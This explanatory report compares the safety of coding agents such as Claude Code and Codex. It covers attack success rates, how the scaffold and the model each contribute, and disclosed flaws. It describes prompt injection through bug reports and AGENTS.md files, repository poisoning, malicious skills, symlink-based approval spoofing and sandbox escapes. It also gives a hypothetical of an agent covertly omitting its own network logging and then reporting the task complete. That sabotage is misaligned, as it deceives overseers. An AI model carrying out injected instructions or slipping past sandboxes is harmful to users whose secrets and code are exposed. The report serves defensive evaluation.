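# Comparing the safety of coding agents built on different scaffolds

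## What is being compared when two coding agents are given safety scores?

A coding agent is a program that lets a large language model read files, edit them and run commands on a computer to do software work for a user. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are the two dominant commercial agents; OpenCode and OpenClaw are open-source alternatives. A coding agent often has its user's own access to files, passwords and the network, so anyone who can trick it can steal or destroy a lot. Researchers stage such attacks in test environments and publish the share that succeed. Each of these safety scores measures a language model and ordinary software working together, and either could be responsible for a good or bad result.

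### One task, step by step

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It keeps no memory from one call to the next and cannot run a command, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. Everything else comes from the scaffold, the software around the model that builds its context, runs its tools, sets permissions and decides when to stop.

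*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. The scaffold puts a lot of text before this request in the model's input. It includes standing instructions, a list of tools such as a shell for running commands, and a description of the sandbox, the restricted environment in which shell commands run, with rules for when to ask the user's permission. The scaffold then adds any instructions the user has stored and the name of the current folder, followed by the request.

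The model first proposes running a command that prints the README. The scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends it all back to the model, which can now propose an edit. This repeats until the model produces an ordinary message to the user instead of another tool request. If the conversation grows too long for the model to take in, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter version.

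A permission check runs after the model proposes an action and before the scaffold executes it, and users can set how strict the check is. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code's Manual mode asks the user before every file edit and shell command, while in Auto mode a classifier (an automatic check) reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. An attack can therefore fail either because the model never proposes the harmful command or because the scaffold does not run it.

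Even the first of these depends partly on the scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write one step of the loop as

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c(s_t))$$

Here $s_t$ is the full state of the run at step $t$, and $c$ is the scaffold's rule for turning that state into the text the model receives. The model, $\pi_\theta$, assigns a probability to each possible next action, and $a_t$ is the action drawn. The model has access to $s_t$ only through $c$, so the same model may propose a different action under a different $c$.

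### Model, scaffold, configuration and product

Terminology in this field is inconsistent. Many papers use "harness" or "framework" for the scaffold and "backbone" for the model. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), part of the confusion arose because "scaffold" first meant what developers assemble before the model runs, such as instructions and tool definitions, while "harness" came to mean the whole surrounding layer. Some writers distinguish the two, but the distinction is hard to maintain because a running agent keeps rebuilding its instructions and tool lists. Here, "scaffold" means the whole layer.

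De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, uses a stricter definition of a harness. The software must run a loop, give the model tools, manage its context and include at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys. The last condition matters for safety because a line in the prompt asking the model to be careful would not meet it. An "evaluation harness" is different software that runs the tests and grades them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the two kinds of harness and adds that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and model together.

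A configuration is one model in one scaffold, with stated versions, settings and permissions. A product is what a company sells under a name, and it can cover many configurations. Bolin notes that OpenAI uses "Codex" for a command-line program, a cloud service and an editor extension, and the command-line program can send its requests to any server that supports the right interface. Claude Code users can switch models during a session.

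Researchers use this freedom more than most customers do. In *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) report an attack success rate of 73.63% for Claude Code running Qwen3-Coder. The study ran no Claude model, so the figure does not measure the safety of Anthropic's product as sold. Changing the model can also change the scaffold, since Codex ships with different standing instructions for different models.

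### Four ways to fail

Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in material the agent reads while doing a legitimate task. Maloyan and Namiot (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* that it works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. One of their examples is a bug report on GitHub, the code-hosting site, with a hidden comment telling the agent to list the user's private login keys. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) collected real attacks from GitHub and replayed them offline against five models. Four never carried out an injected instruction. The fifth, a small, fast model of the sort a developer might run on every incoming bug report, carried one out in about one case in five. In one of those cases, it contacted the attacker's address and printed the machine's environment variables, where programs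 often keep passwords.

In repository poisoning, an attacker plants malicious code or instructions in a code repository so that an agent working there triggers them. The planted material doesn't have to persuade anyone. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Horse*, place it on a path that the user's task will execute anyway, so the harm is a side effect of the work. For example, if the test suite loads a file containing malicious lines, an agent runs those lines when it runs the tests. Repository poisoning overlaps with injection, since an instruction hidden in a repository file belongs to both categories.

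Sometimes the harmful request comes from the user. Feng and colleagues built 2,653 such tasks, each of which breaks a harmful aim into steps that look like routine debugging or maintenance. The agent should stop when given one of these tasks, whereas it should respond to an injection by ignoring the planted text and finishing the job.

In sabotage, the agent itself covertly undermines the task or the people overseeing it, without any outside attacker. For example, a user might ask for a script that logs everything the agent does, and the agent might leave out the check that would record its own network traffic, then report the script complete. Because there is no planted text for a filter to catch, a good score against injected instructions gives little reason to expect a good score on sabotage.

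### Attack success rate and alert rate

Most of the studies report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves the goal. Some also report an alert rate, the share of attacked runs in which the agent flags the malicious content. In a hypothetical test of 200 runs in poisoned repositories, a secret reaches the attacker in 30 runs, so the ASR is 15%. The agent warns the user in 50 runs, so the alert rate is 25%. Ten runs count toward both rates because the agent gave its warning after the secret had left. In the remaining 130 runs, the attack failed and the agent gave no warning, perhaps because it never reached the poisoned file.

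Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, measured both the attack success rate and the alert rate, and counted a failed attack as an alert only if the agent explicitly identified the suspicious content. Their main experiment put Codex with the model GPT-5.4 through 1,920 runs. When the user asked the agent to run the project's tests, the attack succeeded in 45.5% of runs and the agent raised an alert in 9.4%. When the user asked it to install and build the project, the figures were 24.9% and 34.9%. Adding written security rules raised the overall alert rate from 10.5% to 14.8% but barely changed the attack success rate, which was 22.3% with the rules and 22.6% without them. The authors attribute this to alerts often coming too late.

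An ASR from one study rarely means the same as an ASR from another. Zhu and colleagues counted a success when a dummy server received the secret, while Feng and colleagues had a second language model read the record of the run and judge whether it was harmful. The denominators differ too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a public competition, divided successful attacks by all chats, including chats in which the contestant never submitted an attack, which lowers the rate. Runs that produce nothing also lower it, because they do no harm even though they do no work. In the GitHub replays, Claude Opus returned no answer in 22 of 43 runs.

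### Two changes at once

Zhu and colleagues also ran their poisoned repositories on other agents. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for three configurations with no added skills or rules (files of extra instructions for the agent).

| Model | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | not run | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | not run | 6.6% | not run |

The attack succeeded 22.6% of the time against Codex with GPT-5.4 and 6.6% of the time against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. This 16-point gap doesn't show whether the model or the scaffold made the difference, because the two agents differ in both. If GPT-5.4 would also score 22.6% inside Claude Code, and Sonnet 4.6 would also score 6.6% inside Codex, then the model explains the whole gap. If those two hypothetical scores were swapped, the scaffold would explain it. The measured results are consistent with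 either case and with any mixture of the two.

The OpenCode column makes the first explanation less plausible, because GPT-5.4 scored 7.7% there with no change of model. But it doesn't show how Sonnet 4.6 would behave inside Codex. The alert rates don't settle the question either. Claude Code had a lower ASR than Codex without warning more often, since its alert rate was 8.5%, slightly below Codex's 10.5%.

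There is also no good reason to assume that either difference is trivial. The models come from different companies, and the scaffolds differ in where they enforce safety. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven systems, found that Codex relies on the operating system to contain the agent, while Claude Code relies on layers of review.

Comparisons that change both the scaffold and the model are common. Maloyan and Namiot rate Claude Code's vulnerability "Low", Codex's command-line program "High" and the code editor Cursor "Critical", in a table that lists products but not models. Yang and colleagues attacked four scaffolds with a different model in each, and overall attack success rates ranged from 64.7% for Claude Code with Opus 4.8 to 75.0% for DeepSeek's scaffold with its V4-Flash model. The attacks also differed, because their system revised each disguise until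 it got past the agent under attack. They caution that such contrasts reflect the choice of model as much as the scaffold.

### Three questions that need different comparisons

A company deciding which product to deploy can use a product comparison as it stands. It will deploy the model and scaffold together, so it doesn't need to know which of them accounts for the score. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about benchmark scores in general. People read the same score as a measure of a model, as a sign of the field's progress and as a guide to deployment, but only the deployment reading is well defined without further information.

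A safety score applies only to the configuration tested. Zhu and colleagues let every agent act without human approval, so their results don't cover a deployment that requires approval for shell commands. Updating the model can also change the score. Yang and colleagues took attacks built for other agents and replayed them on OpenClaw. Replacing the model GLM-5.2 with its successor, GLM-5.3, cut the average attack success rate from 55.7% to 28.4%. A buyer also needs to know whether the agent completed its tasks. One table in *Beyond the Payload* records no completed tasks in 610 runs for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. That looks more like a scoring error than a real result, but until it is explained, the 6.6% figure is a weak reason to buy the product.

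Someone building their own agent wants to know which model is more robust, which requires running the competing models in the same scaffold. An engineer choosing or improving a scaffold needs to run the same model in each candidate. Either result may hold only for the particular scaffold or model that the tester kept fixed. Without such a test, a team that treats the gap between 6.6% and 22.6% as a difference between models, and moves Sonnet 4.6 into its own scaffold for safety, is relying on a number that nobody has measured.

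## How can a scaffold make the same model safer or less safe?

A scaffold affects safety both through the text it gives the model and through what it does with the model's proposals. For an attack that hides in material the agent reads, the attack success rate splits along the same line:

$$\text{ASR} = e \times p \times x$$

Here $e$ is the share of attacked runs in which the planted material reaches the model, $p$ is the share of those runs in which the model proposes the harmful action, and $x$ is the share of those proposals that the scaffold carries out to the attacker's benefit. With invented values of 0.8, 0.25 and 1, the ASR is 20%. A warning in the prompt that halves $p$ lowers the ASR to 10%. A sandbox that instead stops nine in ten harmful actions lowers it to 2%.

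Suppose the attacker finds a disguise that deceives the model every time, with or without the warning, so that $p$ is 1. The ASR is then 80% with the warning and 8% with the sandbox. Once the model is deceived, only the parts of the scaffold that act on $x$ can still prevent harm. In repository poisoning, the model is often deceived from the start, because the harmful step is part of the user's own task.

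### Parts that change what the model sees or decides

The system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the model's input, affects $p$. It can instruct the model to treat file contents as information rather than orders, or to finish the job without bothering the user. Warnings about untrusted text have not worked well. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* describes an attack, found by researchers at Tenet, that used fake error reports in the monitoring service Sentry. The agents ran the attacker's code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. Zhu and colleagues also tried written security rules in their poisoned repositories, and the ASR barely changed.

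A scaffold can also track where each piece of text came from and put labels around untrusted content, such as a web page, to identify it as outside material for the model. But the labels are only text, so the model can fail to act on them, and a hostile page can include fake ones.

The tool set affects all three terms. Every tool that fetches outside material raises $e$. *AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* (Smith, 2026) reports flaws in the browsers inside five coding tools, including Cursor, Codex and Claude Desktop. Malicious pages could use these flaws to steal credentials and could get agents to turn off their own safeguards. Tool descriptions affect $p$ because the model chooses tools partly by reading them, and a third party can hide instructions in the descriptions it writes. Removing a tool can lower $x$, but not by much if the agent keeps an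 unrestricted shell, which can do most of what the removed tool did.

Many scaffolds look for a rule file in the project folder, often called AGENTS.md, and in every run they load it before the user's request. An attacker who can write to that file gets an $e$ close to 1, and keeps it in later sessions. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* describes a persistent injection of this kind against Codex. OpenAI responded by hardening its repository workflows and documenting AGENTS.md as an untrusted input.

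Skills are packages of instructions for particular kinds of work, and developers often install them from public marketplaces. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) relays results from a test of 2,826 malicious skill files, which succeeded about 96% of the time on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, and 72% to 74% of the time on Qwen Code. The two products probably ran different models, so the gap isn't evidence about their scaffolds. A bad skill may contain nothing that looks like an attack. SentinelOne's *When Your AI Coding Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* describes marketplace skills that influence which outside software packages Claude Code installs. A scaffold can reduce the risk somewhat by listing only each skill's name and purpose and letting the model load the rest when it needs it, which keeps most of a malicious skill out of unrelated tasks.

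Context compression, which shortens the history of a long run, could make an agent safer or less safe. A summary might help by dropping an instruction planted in a web page. But it might also drop the user's order to leave the production database alone, or keep the planted instruction without the label showing that it came from a web page, so that it looks like the agent's own notes. Memory that persists between sessions carries the same risk into later tasks.

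A subagent is a separate run of a model, with a fresh history, that handles part of the task for the main agent. The scaffold can give it fewer tools than the main agent has. If a subagent can read web pages but can't write files or run commands, an instruction injected into a page can do little directly. But the instruction can still reach the main agent through the subagent's report, and the main agent has more tools and may give the report more weight than it would give the web page.

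Step budgets, which cap how long a run can last, lower the ASR because the run may end before the agent opens the poisoned file or completes a multi-step theft. The run may also end before the agent finishes the user's work, so a low ASR under a tight budget is weak evidence of good security.

### Parts that limit what a decision can do

Approval prompts, automatic action reviewers, sandboxes, network limits and tool restrictions on subagents all act on $x$, but they fail for different reasons. An approval prompt, for example, depends on a person who understands the proposed action and is still paying attention after many prompts that day.

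An automatic reviewer doesn't get tired, but if it is a language model that reads the same poisoned text, a disguise that fooled the first model may fool it too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports a broader objection, that an agent with the autonomy to decide what is safe to execute creates a new trust boundary for attackers to target. A reviewer that reads only the user's request and the proposed command, not the repository, should be harder to fool, but it also has less information for judging whether an unusual command is legitimate.

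A sandbox makes the operating system block certain actions, whatever any model decides. Similarly, network limits can stop malicious code that has read a password from sending it to an address the scaffold blocks. Neither control protects the project itself, because most coding work requires the agent to change the project's code. A deceived agent inside a perfect sandbox can still write a security hole into the user's program.

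### Three flaws in the scaffold

These controls are ordinary software and have ordinary bugs. Three disclosures in 2026 concerned bugs of this kind in widely used coding agents.

The first involved plugins, which add third-party tools and skills to an agent. A plugin's owner could pass a security review and then swap in malicious code, so marketplaces pin each plugin to the exact version that a reviewer checked. *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September by AIR, a company that sells security for agent add-ons, showed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version but never verified that they received it. Anyone who controlled a plugin's repository could supply different code, and the installation would still appear to match the pin. The attack didn't require a click from the user or a mistake by the model. The scaffold installs plugins without involving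 the model, so no improvement in $p$ would have helped.

AIR argues that marketplaces can't fully solve the problem because the missing check belongs inside the agent. Anthropic fixed Claude Code in June, although Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found no mention of the fix in the release notes. OpenAI fixed Codex and listed the change publicly. Constantin (2026) reports in *Plugin4Shell* that Microsoft had shipped no fix for Copilot by 21 September, and that Google won't fix Gemini CLI because it is retiring the product.

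Wiz's *GhostApproval*, a disclosure from July, concerns symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. In six coding assistants, a malicious repository could use such a link to make the agent write to a sensitive file outside the project. Several of the assistants asked the user to approve the edit but displayed only the link's harmless name. In Wiz's test of Claude Code, the model's reasoning included the real target, but the approval prompt left it out. Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf wrote the file first and then offered to undo the change, while Augment didn't ask the user at all.

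GhostApproval depends partly on the model, because the model has to propose the edit. A more cautious model might have refused. In the Claude Code and Amazon Q tests, though, the model recognised the link and went ahead anyway, which left the user as the last safeguard.

Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the flaw. Anthropic rejected the report because the user had chosen to trust the folder and had then approved the edit. It called this "outside our current threat model", meaning that Claude Code is not supposed to withstand such an attack. Wiz replies that consent requires accurate information. Wiz has the better argument, since an approval prompt is most useful when the user was wrong to trust the folder. Anthropic later told Wiz that a warning about symbolic links had shipped in version 2.1.32, nine days before the report. That is hard to reconcile with Wiz's list of affected versions, which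 includes the later Claude Code 2.1.42. Wiz agrees that versions from 2.1.173 onward warn the user. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* found no evidence that anyone had exploited GhostApproval in a real attack.

Later in July, *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) described seven ways to get past the boundaries of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent obeyed its sandbox and wrote only a file it had permission to write, but a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or relied on that file. Many development tools automatically scan a project folder, load its settings and start helper programs, so an agent that can write a settings file may be able to run code outside the sandbox.

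Other escapes had different causes. Codex let one command skip approval because the command's name suggested that it only read data, but some uses of it did more. Three of the products let the agent reach a background service with much broader powers than its own. One Antigravity sandbox allowed every operation except those on a list of dangerous ones, and the list was incomplete.

Cohen and colleagues list the Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI findings as fixed, and OpenAI paid a bounty for the Codex command flaw. Google accepted the two Antigravity reports as valid but downgraded them, reasoning that an attacker would first have to get the user to trust a malicious repository. This reasoning is weaker for a coding agent than for most software, because developers often open other people's repositories.

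The table gives the vendors' responses at the time of each disclosure, or in late September for Plugin4Shell. "Not named" means only that the disclosure doesn't mention the product.

| Product | Plugin4Shell | GhostApproval | July sandbox escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | fixed | rejected; later versions warn | not named |
| Codex | fixed | not named | fixed |
| GitHub Copilot | no fix reported | not named | not named |
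| Gemini CLI | no fix planned | not named | fixed |
| Cursor | not named | fixed | fixed |
| Antigravity | not named | fixed | downgraded |
| Amazon Q Developer | not named | fixed | not named |
| Augment | not named | no fix yet | not named |
| Windsurf | not named | no fix yet | not named |

### Why attack scores and vulnerability counts miss these flaws

An attack success rate is an average over a particular list of attacks. If none of them uses a given flaw, the score doesn't reflect it, even if an attacker who knew about the flaw could exploit it every time. For example, a configuration could score 0% against a thousand injected instructions and still install a plugin that an attacker had swapped in.

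The usual test set-up makes such misses likely. Most tests give hostile text or code to a working agent after any plugins have been installed. A bare test container may lack the editor extensions and background services that made the July escapes possible. Some escapes take effect only when another program opens the file, which may happen after grading has ended. Zhu and colleagues ran their agents without approval prompts, so a misleading prompt couldn't affect the scores.

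Counting published vulnerabilities looks like a natural supplement, but it measures something else. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman (2026), in *Bad Vibes*, a talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference, described more than 80 flaws that they had reported to the makers of about 20 coding agents. Those reports had produced 18 CVEs, which are entries in the public register of known vulnerabilities, including some that were reserved but not yet public. Their tables show how loosely the two numbers are related:

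| Product | Flaws reported | CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 14 | 3 |
| Cursor | 13 | 3 |
| Codex | 10 | 0 |
| Cline | 2 | 2 |

Codex has a fifth as many reported flaws as the open-source agent Cline, so Cline looks worse by CVE count. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman conclude that an agent with few CVEs probably has more vulnerabilities than its count suggests. They found that most of the large vendors fixed bugs quickly but were slow to assign CVEs.

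The number of reports is also a poor way to rank products, because it depends on where researchers looked and for how long, and popular products attract more researchers. Wiz examined six assistants for GhostApproval and found a version of the flaw in all six, so a product's absence from that list is little evidence that it is safe.

Vendors also disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. The security company PromptArmor reported that Copilot's command-line agent could run malicious commands without approval. GitHub confirmed the behaviour but called it a known issue that posed no significant risk, according to PromptArmor's *GitHub Copilot CLI Downloads and Executes Malware*. For the flaws that eSecurity Planet covered in August, Anthropic assigned a CVE to its own, while Google gave its flaw the maximum severity score of 10. Plugin4Shell, a flaw shared by four major products, had no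 CVE as of 18 September, according to Digital Matters, so a search of the CVE register would not have found it.

### Testing one component at a time

To measure how much each part of a scaffold contributes, a tester needs a scaffold with parts that switch on and off, because a product's overall score and a list of its bugs don't separate the effects of each part. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, built one called NanoHarness to study how well agents do software work. They started with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold in which the model works through a command line, and added components one at a time: file tools, context compression, a to-do list for planning, skills that load on demand, and two kinds of subagent.

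They tested each version with two models on the 200 tasks of ProgramBench, in which an agent has to write a whole program that behaves like an existing one. The first row below gives the starting scores, and the other rows give the change from those scores in percentage points.

| Scaffold | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 42.88 | 45.14 |
| with file tools | +4.57 | +3.54 |
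| with task-specific subagents | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| with context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| with all components (NanoHarness) | +7.37 | +6.21 |

The task-specific subagents had jobs suited to ProgramBench, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's. General-purpose subagents, with roles such as architecture design and test generation, lowered the scores of both models. Planning helped a little, and skills helped DeepSeek more than Qwen. Hu and colleagues suggest that compression hurt performance because it discarded requirements and debugging details that the agent needed later. Compression could also discard a security restriction.

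The effects of individual components don't simply add up. Tested separately, file tools and task-specific subagents raised Qwen's score by a combined 10.48 points, more than the full NanoHarness did, though NanoHarness also included the two components that lowered the score on their own. The benefit of a scaffold also varied with the model and the task. On tasks that involved repairing reported bugs, OpenCode's advantage over mini-SWE-agent shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 with the strongest. On ProgramBench, only the newest models benefited consistently from OpenCode. A safety component tested with one model could easily have a different effect with another.

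Hu and colleagues left out permissions, logging and the execution environment, which they regard as engineering matters or outside constraints. That is reasonable for a capability study, but it excludes most of the parts that act on $x$. An equivalent safety study would treat approval rules, an action reviewer, a sandbox and network limits as components that can be switched on and off. It would also need somewhere for stolen data to go. The ProgramBench containers had no network access, so the agent could not have sent a secret out of them.

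The safety study would have to run every version on clean tasks as well as attacked ones, and record $e$, $p$ and $x$ separately, because a scaffold may change the ASR without changing how easily the model is deceived. Context compression, for example, cut the average run from 104 steps to 62 with Qwen, and from 142 to 54 with DeepSeek. An agent that takes half as many steps will probably open fewer poisoned files, so its ASR may fall. Task-specific subagents would have the opposite effect, since they more than doubled Qwen's tool calls and so gave it more opportunities to encounter hostile content.

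A tester can check the parts of the scaffold that affect $x$ without using a model. The tester feeds harmful actions straight into the scaffold, as if a model had proposed them, and records which ones take effect and what the approval prompt displays. This amounts to setting $p$ to 1, and it could have exposed GhostApproval without a successful injection.

A component's measured effect also depends on whether the tester adds it to a bare scaffold or removes it from a full one. A sandbox might prevent most of the harm when it is the only defence, but appear to do nothing when a good action reviewer already blocks the same commands. Testing every combination of the five components in NanoHarness and the four safety controls would take 512 scaffolds for each model. Testing each of the nine alone, and then the full scaffold with each one missing, would take 20, including the bare and full versions.

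## How can the model's share of a difference be separated from the scaffold's?

Switching a scaffold's parts on and off while keeping the model fixed shows what each part does with that model. Comparing two finished products is harder because their models differ as well as their scaffolds, and a scaffold's effect can depend on the model it uses.

### Four designs

The simplest design compares products, each with its own model and scaffold. Vendors' published scores usually come from such set-ups. The software company Morph keeps a leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult coding tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest vendor-reported score on it in November 2026, at 89.9%.

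A locked-scaffold design runs every model in the same scaffold. Scale AI, which released SWE-Bench Pro, keeps a separate list of locked-scaffold results, where the top score was 61.5%, for Muse Spark 1.1. The 28-point gap between the two lists is not evidence that Opus 5.5 is a better model than Muse Spark 1.1, because the scaffolds differ. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also locks the scaffold, running every model in Terminus-2, which offers a command line and no other tools.

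The reverse design keeps the model fixed and changes the scaffold. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two versions of a scaffold on 169 coding tasks, with a tight limit on how much text the model could take in at once. The first version gave the model the full history of the run. The second shortened old tool results as space ran out and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The model solved 43 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second.

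A crossed design runs every chosen model in every chosen scaffold. For example, *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent.

A formula makes it easier to see what each design can establish. Write the score of model $m$ in scaffold $s$ as

$$y(m,s) = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_s + \gamma_{ms}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all configurations. The model effect $\alpha_m$ is model $m$'s average across the scaffolds minus $\mu$, and the scaffold effect $\beta_s$ is scaffold $s$'s average across the models minus $\mu$. The interaction $\gamma_{ms}$ is the rest of the score, which arises because a scaffold's effect differs from model to model. The table shows what a difference between two scores contains under each design, for models 1 and 2 and scaffolds A and B.

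| Design | Comparison | What the difference contains |
|---|---|---|
| Product against product | $y(1,A) - y(2,B)$ | $(\alpha_1-\alpha_2) + (\beta_A-\beta_B) + (\gamma_{1A}-\gamma_{2B})$ |
| Locked scaffold | $y(1,A) - y(2,A)$ | $(\alpha_1-\alpha_2) + (\gamma_{1A}-\gamma_{2A})$ |
| Fixed model, varied scaffold | $y(1,A) - y(1,B)$ | $(\beta_A-\beta_B) + (\gamma_{1A}-\gamma_{1B})$ |
| Crossed | all four scores | each term separately |

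The 16-point gap between Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 is a difference between whole products, so it combines all three terms. Using the same scaffold for every model removes the scaffold term $\beta$ but leaves the interaction $\gamma$, so the resulting ranking of models is valid for that scaffold and may be wrong for another. Similarly, a ranking of scaffolds tested with a single model may be wrong for other models. Only the crossed design has enough cells to calculate $\gamma$.

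A crossed design also lets the analyst say how much of the variation in the scores goes with each term. With $M$ models, $S$ scaffolds and one score per cell, the sums of squares are

$$SS_M = S\sum_m \alpha_m^2 \qquad SS_S = M\sum_s \beta_s^2 \qquad SS_{MS} = \sum_{m,s}\gamma_{ms}^2$$

If no cell is missing, these add up to the total squared distance of the scores from $\mu$. Dividing each by that total gives the model's share, the scaffold's share and the interaction's share.

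### Four cells from AgentHazard

AgentHazard, a benchmark from Feng and colleagues that tests harmful user requests rather than prompt injection, crosses models with scaffolds. In a typical task, the user asks the agent to fix a failing program by filling in missing content, and the only content that works also does something harmful, such as opening a back door. The percentages for most configurations are consistent with a subset of about 1,000 of the 2,653 tasks.

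The table gives the attack success rate for two generations of Kimi, a model family from Moonshot AI, in two scaffolds.

| Model | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 71.1% | 24.6% | 47.85% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 50.0% | 78.3% | 64.15% |
| Average | 60.55% | 51.45% | 56.0% |

The model effects are each model's difference from the overall average of 56.0, which is −8.15 points for Kimi-K2 and +8.15 for Kimi-K2.5. The scaffold effects are +4.55 for OpenClaw and −4.55 for Claude Code. From these effects alone, Kimi-K2 in OpenClaw should score 56.0 − 8.15 + 4.55, or 52.4. It scored 71.1, so the interaction in that cell is 18.7. In a two-by-two table, the interaction has the same size in every cell, with alternating signs.

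The sums of squares are therefore 4 × 8.15² = 265.7 for the model, 4 × 4.55² = 82.8 for the scaffold and 4 × 18.7² = 1,398.8 for the interaction. The model accounts for 15% of the total, the scaffold for 5% and the interaction for 80%.

The effect of a scaffold change on Kimi-K2 does not predict its effect on Kimi-K2.5. Moving Kimi-K2 from OpenClaw to Claude Code cut the attack success rate by 46.5 percentage points. The same cut would give Kimi-K2.5 a rate of 3.5% in Claude Code, but the measured rate is 78.3%.

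The reversal appears in all ten of AgentHazard's risk categories, so a handful of odd tasks can't explain it. It may still have little to do with safety, because Kimi-K2 may have handled Claude Code's tools badly, which would have made it fail at harmful and harmless work alike. The benchmark has no harmless tasks to test this.

### What changes with six models

Feng and colleagues ran six models in both OpenClaw and Claude Code, and ran the same six in a third scaffold, IFlow.

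| Model | OpenClaw | Claude Code | IFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 24.1% | 20.4% | 80.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 71.1% | 24.6% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64.1% | 57.8% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 63.0% | 65.6% | 82.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 50.0% | 78.3% | 84.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 70.8% | 82.9% | 89.0% |
| Average | 57.2% | 54.9% | 83.5% |

When only OpenClaw and Claude Code are compared across the six models, the model accounts for 69% of the variation in attack success rate, the scaffold for under 1%, and the interaction between them for 30%. The choice of scaffold can matter a lot for an individual model, even though the average attack success rate differs by only 2.2 points between the two scaffolds. Kimi-K2's rate differs by 46.5 points, and Kimi-K2.5's differs by 28.3 points in the opposite direction, which offsets much of Kimi-K2's difference in the average.

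Feng and colleagues write that attack success rates are "consistently higher" in OpenClaw and IFlow than in Claude Code. Their figures support this for IFlow but not for OpenClaw, where three of the six models had lower rates than in Claude Code. Without Kimi-K2, the average rate for the other five models is 6.6 points lower in OpenClaw than in Claude Code, so which of these two scaffolds looks worse depends on one model.

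The main results omit Qwen3-32B in Claude Code, but an appendix that breaks the results down by type of attack shows that attacks on this configuration succeeded about 0.6% of the time, compared with 59.2% for the same model in OpenClaw. Including it would widen the average gap between the two scaffolds from 2.2 percentage points to about 10. The low rate seems more likely to come from a faulty connection between the model and Claude Code than from caution, since the same model's rate in IFlow was 82.4%.

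The shares are just as sensitive to what goes into the grid:

| Models and scaffolds included | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Kimi models, OpenClaw and Claude Code | 15% | 5% | 80% |
| Six models, OpenClaw and Claude Code | 69% | under 1% | 30% |
| The same without Kimi-K2 | 87% | 3% | 10% |
| The same without Qwen2.5-72B | 35% | under 1% | 64% |
| Six models, all three scaffolds | 31% | 36% | 33% |

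Qwen2.5-72B has low rates in both OpenClaw and Claude Code, which widens the range of the model averages, and leaving it out halves the model's share of the difference. Every model did worst in IFlow, so adding that scaffold raises the scaffold's share from almost nothing to more than a third. The finding that the model explains 69% of the difference therefore holds only for the six models and two scaffolds compared, and a buyer learns more from the separate results for each model and scaffold pair.

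Someone ranking models has to count the interaction between model and scaffold as error, but someone choosing a product wants it included. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) treats the scaffolds in a leaderboard as a sample from a wider population and estimates how well the leaderboard's rankings would hold up with other scaffolds and tasks. Across nine capability benchmarks, reliability on a scale from 0 to 1 was at least 0.935 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking the models themselves.

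More tasks would barely help. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the reliability of a model ranking approaches

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MS}^2/n_s}$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance of the model effects, $\sigma_{MS}^2$ is the variance of the interactions and $n_s$ is the number of scaffolds. Only testing in more scaffolds shrinks the second term of the denominator. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability from 0.148 to 0.153.

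### Percentage points and odds

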